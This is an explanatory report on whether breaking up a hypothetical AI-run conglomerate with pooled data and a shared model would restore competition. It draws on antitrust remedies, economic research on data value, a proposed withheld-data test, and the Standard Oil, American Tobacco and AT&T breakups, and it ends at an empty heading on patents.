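# Would breaking up AI-run conglomerates with a data advantage work?

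## The kind of firm in question, the possible remedies, and what success means

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, allows courts and public agencies to act against a firm that uses a dominant position to shut out rivals. Their most drastic remedy is a breakup, which splits one firm into several with separate owners. The United States broke up Standard Oil after a Supreme Court ruling in 1911, and the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. Both firms owed much of their power to physical assets, Standard Oil to its refineries and pipelines and AT&T to its telephone exchanges and lines.

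The question is whether breaking up a conglomerate would restore competition if AI largely ran it and its advantage came from data and an AI model that all its businesses shared. No conglomerate is yet run by AI throughout, so the evidence comes from older breakups, current technology firms, and research on data and AI. Some of this evidence applies to such a firm better than the rest.

### What makes such a firm

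A conglomerate owns businesses that neither compete with one another nor supply one another. *Digital conglomerates and EU competition policy* (Bourreau and de Streel, 2019), a paper financed by the telecoms operators' association ETNO, takes this definition from the European Commission's merger guidelines. The firm at issue also pools the data from all its businesses and uses it to train a shared model, a single AI model that every division uses and that makes or guides most decisions, including those on prices, stock, credit limits and staffing.

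Alphabet, Amazon and Meta own many lines of business. Bourreau and de Streel observed that by 2019 Amazon had expanded from selling books into payments, cloud computing and film production. Google, which Alphabet owns, had added maps, operating systems and devices to its search business, and Facebook, now Meta, had added messaging and virtual reality to its social network.

These firms pool data too, though outsiders see only part of it. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, it promised the European Commission not to use individual Fitbit data for advertising. Kwoka and Valletti (2021), in *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy*, doubt that the promise achieves much, because Google could train an algorithm on a limited dataset that joins Fitbit records to those from Search, Gmail and YouTube, then apply the learned predictions to everybody else. Evidence on Amazon is more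 ambiguous. Bourreau and de Streel cite Zhu and Liu's study of 163,853 products, which found that Amazon was more likely to enter popular categories. That pattern is consistent with Amazon using private sales data, but it could also have used public bestseller lists.

Present firms fall furthest short in management by AI, and the businesses that AI does manage are tiny. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where the start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent a budget of $21,000 and authority over hiring and orders. The agent secured permits and supplier accounts, but within about a month it had spent over $16,000 against $5,700 in sales, and had bought 3,000 rubber gloves. At a San Francisco store that the same start-up runs, an AI manager decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager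 just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI had lost track of a policy it wrote itself. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI plans a more ambitious trial, in which it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Trials in single shops are poor evidence of how soon AI could manage a large firm.

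Regulators' current AI cases mostly concern the AI supply chain itself. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American and European scrutiny of the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open models.

### The example firm and its economies of scope

The rest of this report uses an invented firm, called the example firm, to make the choices concrete. It has four divisions: an assistant that answers questions and runs errands for its users, an online shop, a lender and a delivery network. Each division supplies a quarter of the firm's data, and the firm trains one shared model on all of it. The assistant's records show what people want, the shop's records show what they buy, the lender's show whether they repay, and the delivery network's show where and when they take parcels. The model can then use a customer's purchases to set her credit limit, and use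 her questions to the assistant to choose what the shop stocks near her. Real divisions would contribute unequal amounts of data, but equal shares keep the arithmetic simple. The firm is not quite a pure conglomerate, because the shop buys delivery from the network.

Economies of scope are the economic reason to keep such divisions together. They exist when one firm can supply several products more cheaply, or better, than separate firms could. For two products in quantities q₁ and q₂, with C as the cost of producing them, the condition is

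C(q₁, q₂) < C(q₁, 0) + C(0, q₂).

Bourreau and de Streel take the idea from Panzar and Willig, who tied such savings to sharable inputs, which a firm acquires for one product and can reuse for another. Data is an obvious candidate. By contrast, economists theorized that managers built many conglomerates of the 1960s and 1970s for their own benefit, and breaking up that kind of firm would destroy little of value. Bourreau and de Streel think this theory fits today's technology firms badly, because founders often still run them or managers own large stakes.

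However, sharable inputs do not by themselves require a single owner. Bourreau and de Streel draw on Teece, who argued that a firm with spare know-how or capacity could sell it to others, and has reason to enter new markets itself only if the market for that input works badly. A breakup therefore destroys only the economies of scope that the successors, the independent firms it creates, cannot recover by contract. Separating the example firm's lender from its shop would sacrifice little efficiency if the lender could license the shop's purchase records on workable terms, but the loss could be large if no such market could function.

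### Remedies and where they cut

A remedy is what a court or agency orders to end an abuse and repair its effects. A structural remedy changes who owns parts of the firm by forcing it to transfer a business or asset to another owner (divestiture). A behavioural remedy leaves ownership unchanged but requires or forbids certain conduct. Behavioural remedies include orders to give rivals specified data (data-sharing remedies) and orders to let them use, adapt or copy the firm's model (model-access remedies). Bougette and Marty (2025) place behavioural remedies on a scale from plain prohibitions to adjustable duties that resemble utility regulation. A continuing duty to supply data or model access would fall towards the regulatory end.

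The OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022), a background note for competition officials, gives the usual argument for structural remedies, which is that they remove the firm's ability and incentive to harm rivals and so leave the agency less to monitor. Behavioural remedies leave the incentive in place. A US court ordered Microsoft to license the protocols that connect servers to desktop computers, with the documentation due within three years. Kwoka and Valletti recount that Microsoft won extra time twice and that hundreds of technical issues were still open when the process ended, nine and a half years after the order. They favour breakups and chose their examples accordingly, but they also say that a supply duty can work when the product and its price are simple, and that an information barrier can work when the units on either side already operate separately. A shared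 model that a firm retrains at will meets neither condition, because it is not a simple product and the units that use it do not operate separately.

The two types can also support each other. Poland's former telephone monopoly withstood years of sanctions for refusing to open its network to rivals. According to the OECD, it complied only when the regulator threatened to split it. Even so, enforcers in digital markets have mostly used behavioural orders, a pattern that the OECD's *Remedies in digital markets in Latin America and the Caribbean* describes as global. In September 2025, a US court rejected a breakup of Google and ordered data-sharing instead, according to *Rent Dissolution vs. Rent Capture*, an advocacy site's review of enforcement.

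A firm can divest a division by selling it or by spinning it off as a new company whose shares go to the firm's existing shareholders. A sale depends on finding a suitable buyer, and the companies rich enough to buy a very large lender or delivery network may be ones an enforcer would not want to grow. A spin-off needs no buyer, but at first the same people own both companies and gain little from competition between them. That overlap fades only as the shares change hands.

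Companies often break themselves up voluntarily. Kwoka and Valletti (2022) cite Johnson & Johnson, General Electric and Toshiba, which had all recently announced plans to break up or spin off major units, as evidence that breakups are feasible. These examples are good evidence that large companies can be split up, but weaker evidence about forced breakups, because those companies chose where to split and expected to profit from the result.

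Where the cut falls matters at least as much as the form of the transfer. The example firm allows three kinds.

| Cut | In the example firm | What changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one business into competitors | Several shops replace one | Customers can choose between rivals |
| Separating stages of supply | The delivery network leaves the shop | The network's owner no longer profits from favouring that shop |
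| Separating unrelated lines | The lender leaves the assistant | Every market has as many firms as before |

Separating unrelated lines of business is the obvious way to break up a conglomerate, but it doesn't immediately add a competitor to any market. The separated firms might later enter one another's markets, which they had no reason to do under one owner. Otherwise, the benefit has to come from ending whatever the divisions gained by being together, such as bundles, cross-subsidies or pooled data. For example, if the lender beat its rivals because it could see what people bought at the shop, separation helps those rivals by making the lender worse at judging borrowers. Customers then benefit only if the added competition is worth more to them than the lost accuracy.

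Splitting a single business has a different weakness. Kwoka and Valletti do not recommend it for technology firms' core platforms, because the forces that tipped the market to one firm would probably do so again. They would instead split firms along the visible "fault lines" between a core business and the operations bought or added later. The example firm has fault lines between its divisions, but none runs through the shared model. A firm that expects a breakup may also erase these fault lines. Kwoka and Valletti mention suspicions that General Motors merged the assembly operations of its five car divisions partly to make separation harder, and that Facebook had similar motives for integrating Instagram and WhatsApp. Even a clean split may not produce a healthy successor. PYMNTS's *The Role of Structural Remedies in Digital Ecosystem Mergers* (2026) warns that products that compete well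 because they belong to an ecosystem may not survive alone.

### Assets that several owners can have at once

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that data is non-rival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same records at once without using them up. Buildings and forklifts are rival, so each firm needs its own. A trained model is also non-rival. Jones and Tonetti point out that an algorithm trained once on driving data can serve one car or a million. Such a model consists of its weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file.

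AT&T's breakup mostly involved dividing assets that only one successor could have. By an insider's account that Kwoka and Valletti cite, the company had two years to distribute 24,000 buildings, 177,000 vehicles and a million employees among eight new companies. Data and model weights can be copied, so the enforcer has more options. It could give every successor a full copy, give each only the data its own division collected, leave the model with one successor that must sell access to the rest, or order the firm to delete the model. The Brazilian competition authority, CADE, also lists separation of data among possible remedies, alongside access and sharing. Ordering separation could stop the pooling without a breakup, and the owner would keep all four divisions.

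Unlike a firm that sells a refinery, a firm that hands over a copy of its model weights still has them unless the order also requires deletion. A copied dataset also stops at the day of the separation. The lender would leave with years of the shop's sales records but receive no new ones, so its advantage would shrink as fast as shopping habits changed. The computers and engineers that train the model are unavailable to one firm while the other uses them, so dividing them is much like dividing AT&T's vehicles.

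The simplest model in Jones and Tonetti shows how much can depend on this choice. Output Y comes from labour L and data D:

Y = D^η × L

The exponent η measures how much data matters. If each successor of the example firm keeps only its own quarter of the data, output per worker falls to 4^(−η) of its old level, which is 87 per cent for an η of 0.1 and 50 per cent for an η of 0.5. If every successor receives a full copy, output per worker does not fall on the first day. Both values of η are illustrations, and the real one has to be measured for each use. The formula also treats the lender's records as interchangeable with the delivery network's and lets the returns to data continue without limit. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that other economists model those returns as bounded.

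Non-rivalry also strengthens the case for data-sharing remedies, since rivals can use the data while the firm goes on using it. But the firm will resist sharing. In Jones and Tonetti's account, firms hoard data, even when wide use would benefit society, because selling it makes a competitor more likely to displace them.

### Four tests

Most jurisdictions, the OECD reports, require a remedy to be effective and proportionate, and they count practicality and lasting results as part of effectiveness. Four tests adapted from those requirements make it possible to compare a breakup with its alternatives:

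1. Does competition improve? Better prices, quality, entry or innovation in the affected markets would count. A larger number of companies would not be enough.
2. What efficiency is lost? This covers the one-off cost of separation and any lasting loss of economies of scope, including a less accurate model.
3. Does the separation last? Re-consolidation would undo it, and that can happen through a merger, cross-shareholdings or contracts that bring separated businesses back into close coordination. For a behavioural remedy, the equivalent question is whether rivals can survive once the order expires.
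4. Can someone carry it out and supervise it? The US Supreme Court warned in its *Trinko* ruling against access duties that would turn a court into a day-to-day regulator. Breakups do not escape the problem either: AT&T's took a decade of judicial oversight.

The standard for all four is the best available alternative. Kwoka and Valletti argue that a breakup need not be costless or perfect, only better than what an enforcer would otherwise do. The OECD adds that cost is still a fair concern for an agency with a small budget. Kwoka and Valletti mostly have weak rules or inaction in mind as the alternative, but for the example firm it might be a well-run data-sharing remedy, which would be harder to beat.

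An American hospital case shows what happens when an agency weighs the risks of a divestiture but not the weaknesses of the alternative. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare bought a neighbouring hospital in 2000, and later studies put the resulting price increases at about 24 per cent. The Federal Trade Commission won its case but declined to order a divestiture, citing the risk of unforeseen costs so long after the merger. It instead ordered the company to set up two separate teams to negotiate with insurers. The risks of a late divestiture were real, but both teams would still work for the same company, and Kwoka and Valletti write that few outside observers believed this arrangement would make the hospitals compete.

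## Finding where the firm's advantage comes from

A breakup removes only the advantages that depend on the divisions having one owner. If the example firm's lender beats its rivals because it employs better engineers, it will still have those engineers after it is separated from the shop, and rivals will gain nothing. An enforcer therefore has to work out where the firm's lead comes from before it chooses a remedy.

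The lead could come from the amount of data in one business, the variety of data across businesses, the trained model, computing power, staff and their methods, or control of distribution (the apps, default settings and bundles through which customers reach a product). In the table, the breakup separates the four divisions without splitting any of them.

| Source of the lead | Breakup | Data-sharing remedy | Model-access remedy |
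|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data in one business | No: each successor keeps its own records | Yes | Partly: rivals get what the model learned, without the records |
| Variety of data across businesses | Yes, unless the successors pool again by contract | Yes, if rivals can match records to the same customer | Partly, as above |
| Trained model | Only if the order also copies, reassigns or deletes it | No: rivals must train their own | Yes |
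| Computing power | Divides it without adding any | No | Partly: rivals avoid the cost of training |
| Staff and methods | Divides the staff, who take their know-how along | No | Only what rivals can learn from the model |
| Control of distribution | Yes, where the cut separates the channel from the product | No | No |

Most real leads will mix several of these. They also feed one another, since a firm with more customers collects more data and can afford more computers. A simple comparison with a rival cannot separate them, because the two firms differ in everything at once. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, set the problem out for search engines. They write the results r that an engine returns as

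r = f(q, I, D; θ(D))

where q is the user's query, I is the engine's index of web pages, D is its data on past searches and θ stands for the parameters of its algorithm. D appears twice because past searches help directly, by showing what earlier users clicked on, and indirectly, when engineers use them to retrain the algorithm. To learn what D contributes, somebody has to change D and hold the rest still.

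### More data of the same kind

For Klein and colleagues, Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data behind its results. More data greatly improved results for rare queries but barely improved those for popular ones. The researchers also asked assessors to rate results from Cliqz, Bing and Google without knowing which engine had produced them. Cliqz roughly matched Google on popular queries. On rare queries, which made up 74 per cent of the traffic, Cliqz's quality fell a lot and Google's only slightly. That share depends on the cutoff between rare and popular, though. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) used logs from two large engines and attributed most searches to popular queries.

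Amazon's demand forecasts follow a similar pattern. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied five years of weekly forecasts for 36 product lines. They separated two ways of having more data: a longer sales history for each product (T weeks) and more products in the same category (N). Statistical theory predicts that the avoidable part of the forecast error shrinks at the rate

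1/√N + 1/√T.

The second term implies that extending the history from one week to 52 removes about 86 per cent of the error due to short history. Another 52 weeks removes only about 4 percentage points more.

Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. For electronics, a long history cut the chance of a large error by about 35 percentage points in the simplest estimate, and by about 10 points after the researchers allowed for general changes over time. They think the true effect lies in between. Adding products to a line made little difference unless the line had only a few thousand. The forecasts also improved steadily independent of the amount of data, which the researchers attribute to better models and infrastructure.

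Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and two of his co-authors worked on the research as Amazon contractors, so an enforcer would want to repeat the analysis independently. The results also cover only forecasting. N counts only retail products, so the results don't show whether loan records or conversations with an assistant would improve a shop's forecasts.

In both studies, data was most valuable where it was scarce, for rare queries and new products. More data therefore protects a firm most when much of its business consists of cases that it sees often enough to learn from but a smaller rival does not. For the example firm's lender, these might be self-employed borrowers in small towns. A breakup would not remove that advantage, because the lender would keep all its own loan records. Data-sharing would reduce it, although Klein and colleagues expect that sharing alone is probably not enough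 to make search competitive.

### Data from the firm's other businesses

Pooling data across divisions mostly adds facts about people already in the firm's records. The economists Hagiu and Wright, cited by Klein and colleagues, distinguish two kinds of learning from customers. Across-user learning improves a product for everyone as it gathers data from more people. For example, the delivery network's data from thousands of trips show which streets flood. Within-user learning improves a product for one customer as it gathers data about her, such as when the assistant records that she is a vegetarian.

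Within-user learning makes a customer reluctant to leave, because a rival would have to learn about her from scratch. An order that let her take her history with her would remove much of that reluctance. It would do little about across-user learning, where the value comes from combining many people's records.

Having more data on each user and having data on more users can also reinforce each other. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that Yahoo's search engine learned faster across users when it had more data on each one. If the same holds for the example firm, the shop's records might improve the lender's decisions about a particular borrower and also help it learn about borrowers in general. Counting only the number of customers would then understate what the firm gains from pooling data. This is indirect evidence about combining a shop with a lender,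 however, because Yahoo's extra data came from the same search business.

*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reviews several field studies that come closer. When Meta lost data on its users' activity elsewhere on the internet, its advertisers paid more to win each new customer. When Alibaba's recommendations stopped using personal data, shoppers engaged less and bought less. In car lending, verified employment records benefited both lenders and borrowers.

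The car loans are the closest match to the example firm because they involve data from outside the lending business. But the lenders got those records through Equifax, a credit bureau, without owning the employers who supplied them. A firm can evidently gain a good deal from varied data that it gets by contract.

All these studies concern search, advertising, retail or credit. There are few public measurements of how much usage data improves current AI assistants and agents. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that companies that keep their models closed will pull ahead in at least one technical area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. An enforcer could not base a case on this forecast. If it is right, the example firm's assistant would gain from its own users in a way that the search studies don't measure, and only a test on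 the actual model would show how much.

### How quickly data loses value

Old records matter less when customers' habits change. Bajari and colleagues consider a forecaster who deals with drifting demand by using only the last M weeks of data. The error from limited history then shrinks at the rate 1/√min(M, T), where T is the number of weeks of data the firm has. Once T reaches M, older records don't reduce this error any further. If M is 52, a shop that has sold a product for a year can forecast its sales about as well as one that has sold it for ten years.

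Evidence from search fits this. After Yahoo and Microsoft cut how long they kept individual users' data to 90 days, users clicked on search recommendations as often as before, according to work by Chiou and Tucker that Lei and colleagues cite.

Where data ages this quickly, a firm's lead depends on a continuing flow of new records. A breakup stops that flow between divisions, and a data-sharing remedy would have to keep supplying rivals with new records. Loan records may well age more slowly than shopping records, since a lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. An enforcer can find out how quickly the data ages by asking what date range of data the model uses in each product, and by testing how much accuracy falls without the oldest records.

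### The lead of the model itself

The shared model may be a less valuable asset than it looks, because leads in general AI ability have been short. The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, gives a rough measure of how short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes a model's score on an index of standard tests and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

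The true lag is probably somewhat longer. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The lag also varies by task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general average.

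A lead of a few months is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before. And a short lead can be profitable if the firm keeps renewing it. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the previous set.

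Even so, a competing lender or shop can download a model that is some months behind the best and adapt it to its own records, though that model won't include what the shared model learned from the example firm's customers. If the example firm has stayed well ahead for years, general model quality probably isn't the reason, unless the firm keeps producing better models than everyone else. In that case, its advantage comes from whatever lets it do so.

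### Computing power and methods

Computing power and better methods are the obvious candidates for the source of the firm's advantage. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The strongest models may have used more, and Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

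This suggests that a rival with good methods could train a competitive model with less computing power than outsiders had assumed. An enforcer who hopes to spread those methods faces a harder task, because developers guard them closely. The evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

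The assessment also gives a reason to doubt that leads will stay short. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. A firm whose model speeds up work on its next model could extend its lead over rivals, making past lags a poor guide. If AI also ran the example firm, some of the know-how that engineers hold today would sit in the shared model. A model-access remedy would then reach more of the firm's methods than it would now, and dividing the staff would reach less. The points about longer leads and about where know-how sits are both inferences.

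### Control of distribution

A firm can also win customers with a product that is no better than its rivals'. The example firm's assistant could send shoppers to its own shop even when prices are lower elsewhere. Blind comparisons help to detect this. If people rate a rival's product just as highly when they can't see the brand, but few of them use it, something other than quality is holding the rival back.

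The comparison will often be less clear. In the ratings that Klein and colleagues collected, Google came first, Bing second and Cliqz third, which was also their order by market share in Germany. That fits an advantage in quality, but default settings could also have a large effect. Lei and colleagues cite work by Allcott and co-authors suggesting that defaults may matter more to the search market than shared data does. An enforcer could compare the firm's market share on devices where its product is the default with its share where customers have to choose.

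Of the six sources, distribution is where a breakup has the clearest advantage over the other remedies. An independent assistant would have no reason to favour the shop unless the shop paid it to. Rivals with perfect copies of the data and model would still struggle to reach customers if the assistant kept steering customers away from them.

### The withheld-data test

For data and the shared model, an enforcer can do more than reason from other firms' experience. It can have the example firm's model run without some of the data and see what gets worse:

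1. For each product, choose a measure that customers or the business would notice, such as the share of bad loans that the lender avoids. Fix it before anybody sees results.
2. Re-test the existing model while blocking its access to one division's records. This is cheap, but it captures only the direct effect of the data, because the weights still contain what the model learned from those records earlier.
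3. Retrain the model from the beginning without those records, with the same methods and computing budget. This captures the indirect effect as well.
4. Repeat the retraining for each product with only its own division's data, which is what a successor would have if the breakup order gave it no copies.
5. Measure the nearest rival's product on the same cases.

If A is accuracy, the share of a product's lead that comes from pooling is

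(A with all data − A with own data only) / (A with all data − A of the nearest rival).

Suppose the lender's model, at a given rate of approvals, catches 80 of every 100 borrowers who would default. It catches 77 without the shop's records, 79 without the assistant's, and 79 without the delivery network's. With only the lender's own records it catches 70, and the nearest rival's model catches 68. Pooling therefore accounts for 10 points of the lender's 12-point lead, and the lender would still be slightly ahead after a breakup. Removing each division's records separately produces losses that add up to only 5 points, because the records overlap. The delivery records, for example, show much of what the shop sold. An enforcer who withheld one division's data at a time would therefore miss half the effect of pooling.

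Pooling might explain little of the shop's lead. If its forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time with all the data and 89 per cent with only its own, while the nearest rival's are right 80 per cent of the time, pooling accounts for one point of the shop's ten-point lead. A breakup would hardly narrow that lead, so the enforcer should look for its source in the shop's own sales records, methods and distribution.

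Lei and colleagues report an experiment that resembles the re-test. A Chinese technology company had been using the market leader's search suggestions to improve its own. For 108 days it withheld the leader's suggestions from a random group among more than two million users. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent on average. The loss shrank from 8 or 9 per cent in the first three weeks to around 4 per cent in the last few, apparently because the company's own suggestions improved as it gathered more searches. A trial of a few weeks would therefore have overstated the data's lasting value by a factor of two. Recovery might be slower elsewhere, since this company had about 100 million monthly search users to learn from.

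The same experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. The researchers estimate that a 4.6 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions lowers clicks on the top search result by only about 0.9 per cent, so the loss in one component can be much larger than the loss in the product that customers care about. Averages can understate the harm because they hide large losses on rare cases, so the enforcer should report those separately.

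Retraining a large model is expensive, so the firm may offer to retrain a small one instead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in training methods help large models a lot but small models little or not at all. The value of a division's data might depend on model size in a similar way. Results from two or three sizes would at least show whether the loss from removing the data grows or shrinks with model size.

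Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is a convenient technical measure, but it may also miss the effect. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and to be helpful assistants. If user feedback enters at that stage, withholding it would leave pretraining loss unchanged even if the assistant became much worse.

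The gap to the nearest rival also changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind a month later, because time had passed without a new release. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. An enforcer that measured the gap on a single day could get almost any answer within that range, so it should average the gap over at least one full cycle.

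Even a well-run test measures the data's value at only one moment. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a firm with more user data can improve its product more cheaply. If a smaller rival invests in something better, the larger firm can quickly copy it, and rivals who foresee this don't invest. So the data could have a large effect on competition even if the test shows only a modest loss. Bajari and colleagues found no sign that adding products set off such a feedback loop in Amazon's forecasts, so the enforcer would need separate evidence, such as rivals' investment plans, before assuming one.

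Finally, the firm has reasons to influence the result. It might want pooling to look very valuable, so that a breakup seems harmful, or nearly worthless, so that rivals seem to have no complaint. A careless retraining run would exaggerate the benefit of pooling, and a test on easy cases would hide it. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the cases and check the training runs. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer can give outsiders this kind of access, but Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. A court would need to see the kind of evidence that METR had to leave out.

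## What past breakups did to prices, output and innovation

The withheld-data test can show that a breakup would weaken the example firm's lender, but not whether borrowers would then get cheaper or better loans. The most direct evidence of that is what happened to customers after earlier breakups. Most of it comes from three American cases: Standard Oil and American Tobacco, which lost in the Supreme Court in 1911, and AT&T, which split up in 1984.

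Economists disagree about what these cases achieved. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall (2001) compared prices, output and market shares before and after the main American decrees, and found very little sign that breakups had helped consumers. He had worked as a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a court order to split in two. Kwoka and Valletti see much the same history as evidence that breakups are workable and mostly beneficial.

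### The oil and tobacco trusts

In 1899 Standard Oil controlled 82 per cent of American refining capacity, along with many of the pipelines that fed it. The 1911 decree dissolved the holding company and gave its shareholders stock in each of its subsidiaries. That left 34 successors by most counts and 38 by Crandall's. Ten were refiners, but they operated so far apart that few customers could choose between them at first. The same shareholders also owned all the successors.

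Crandall argues that the decree came too late to matter. New oilfields had opened in Texas, Oklahoma and California, where rivals such as Gulf built their own pipelines, and Standard's share of refining had already fallen to 64 per cent by 1911. The successors' combined share fell to about 50 per cent by 1920, a decline of 2.7 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent a year before the breakup. But the combined share doesn't measure competition among the successors, because it stays the same when one takes customers from another.

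He also estimated how far crude oil output and prices in 1912–1917 departed from what national income, electricity production and earlier trends would predict. Prices showed no clear change, and output was lower if anything. The price estimate is very imprecise. In 1958 dollars, a barrel cost a few dollars, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 70 cents to a rise of about $1.70. The test also covers crude oil, which Standard mostly bought, rather than the petrol and kerosene it sold, because yearly prices for those don't go back far enough. The First World War also takes up more than half of the 1912–1917 period.

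Share prices offer another way to judge the decrees, since investors should mark a company down if they expect competition to cut its profits. The usual method first estimates how the return on a company's shares in month t, r, moves with the return on the whole market, R:

r_t = α + βR_t + u_t

The excess return, u, is the part of a share's return that market movements do not explain. In a 1977 study that Crandall reports, the economist Malcolm Burns found that Standard Oil's shares gained more after the Supreme Court's decision than they had lost when the government filed its case. Crandall's own estimates for the months around the filing and the two court rulings add up to a loss of only about 8 per cent. Burns thought investors had recognised that the decree was harmless. Crandall suggests instead that Standard had no market power left to lose in the regions where the industry was growing.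 Both explanations suggest that the breakup achieved little, but share prices track expected profits, not what customers pay. Investors might also have expected the successors to run better as separate companies.

American Tobacco is the better test of splitting one business into direct rivals. In 1910 the trust made 86 per cent of American cigarettes. The breakup decree left American with 37 per cent of national output and gave Liggett & Myers 28 per cent and Lorillard 15 per cent. The real price of domestic and blended cigarettes, which made up most sales, rose by about 10 per cent between 1910 and 1913, while that of the more expensive Turkish brands fell by about 6 per cent. The companies fought for market share mostly through advertising. From 1912 to 1949 the four largest, which by then included Reynolds, the maker of Camel, earned an average of 17.5 per cent a year on their tangible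 net worth, about the same as the trust had earned.

Nobody knows what the trust would have charged had it survived, but profits like these are unlikely under vigorous price competition. The trust's large shareholders kept important positions in all three successors, and three firms can learn not to undercut one another. If an enforcer split the example firm's shop into three shops with the same shareholders, the result could easily be the same.

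### AT&T and the equal-access rule

Before 1984, AT&T's Bell System ran more than 85 per cent of local telephone service in the United States and had similar shares of long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Rival long-distance companies had to connect to Bell's local exchanges to reach customers, and the government argued that owning those exchanges gave AT&T the means and the motive to shut rivals out.

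The decree moved AT&T's local networks into seven independent regional companies. It required those companies to connect every long-distance carrier on the same terms, a rule known as equal access, and barred them from making equipment and from carrying calls between regions. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue then fell from 90 per cent in 1984 to 65 per cent in 1990 and 45 per cent in 1997.

Crandall accepts that the decree started this competition but credits equal access for it. His evidence comes from two countries that opened their long-distance markets without separating the local network.

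| Country | Separate owner for local networks? | Equal access? | Entrants' share of long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | 35% in 1990, six years after the breakup |
| Canada | No | Yes | 35% in 1999, seven years after opening |
| United Kingdom | No | No | About 27% in 1998, some 14 years after opening |

Canada had no breakup, but its entrants did about as well as American ones. British entrants, which lacked equal access, did worse. Revenue per minute also fell faster in Canada, and by 1998 it was lower than in the United States. Crandall thinks a likely reason is that Canada's local companies remained free to sell long-distance calls.

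The comparison is useful because it separates two parts of the American decree that took effect together. But it covers only three countries, and Canada went later, so its entrants could buy newer equipment. Two of the largest, AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada, also carried the names of companies already competing in the United States. Prices are even harder to interpret than market shares, because American regulators had charged part of the cost of local networks to long-distance calls. A change in that policy could have cut long-distance rates without any new competition.

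It is also unclear who would have enforced equal access if AT&T had still owned the exchanges. Crandall says the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, could have ordered equal access ten years earlier. But by his own account, the commission first tried to stop the main entrant, MCI, from selling ordinary long-distance calls, and then failed to get it adequate connections.

Other regulators have had mixed results with access rules. Britain's telecoms regulator first made BT, the former monopoly, keep separate accounts and let broadband rivals use its network. Kwoka and Valletti recount that most of the interested companies left the market. In 2005, facing a possible breakup, BT moved the lines running into customers' homes to a separately run division and made 236 binding commitments. Rivals then invested, and consumers benefited, although BT still owned the network.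 American electricity regulators were less successful. In 1992 they ordered utilities to carry independent producers' power on equal terms, but they could not tell whether the utilities' prices were fair, and tightening the rules had little effect. Most states eventually began forcing utilities to sell their power stations.

So equal access can work without a breakup, but only if the regulator is able and willing to enforce it. AT&T's regulator had not managed to enforce it in the decade before the breakup.

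The equipment market gives clearer evidence that separation itself mattered. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites research by Olley and Pakes showing that the Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's own manufacturer, in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986. Equal access for long-distance carriers can't easily explain this fall, because it did not govern what the local companies bought. After the breakup, they no longer had an owner whose factory they were supposed to favour. The number of companies making telephone apparatus also rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, though some of that growth may have come from earlier rules that let customers attach their own telephones.

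This is probably the best historical evidence that the example firm's assistant would stop favouring its shop if the two had separate owners.

### Patents after the breakups

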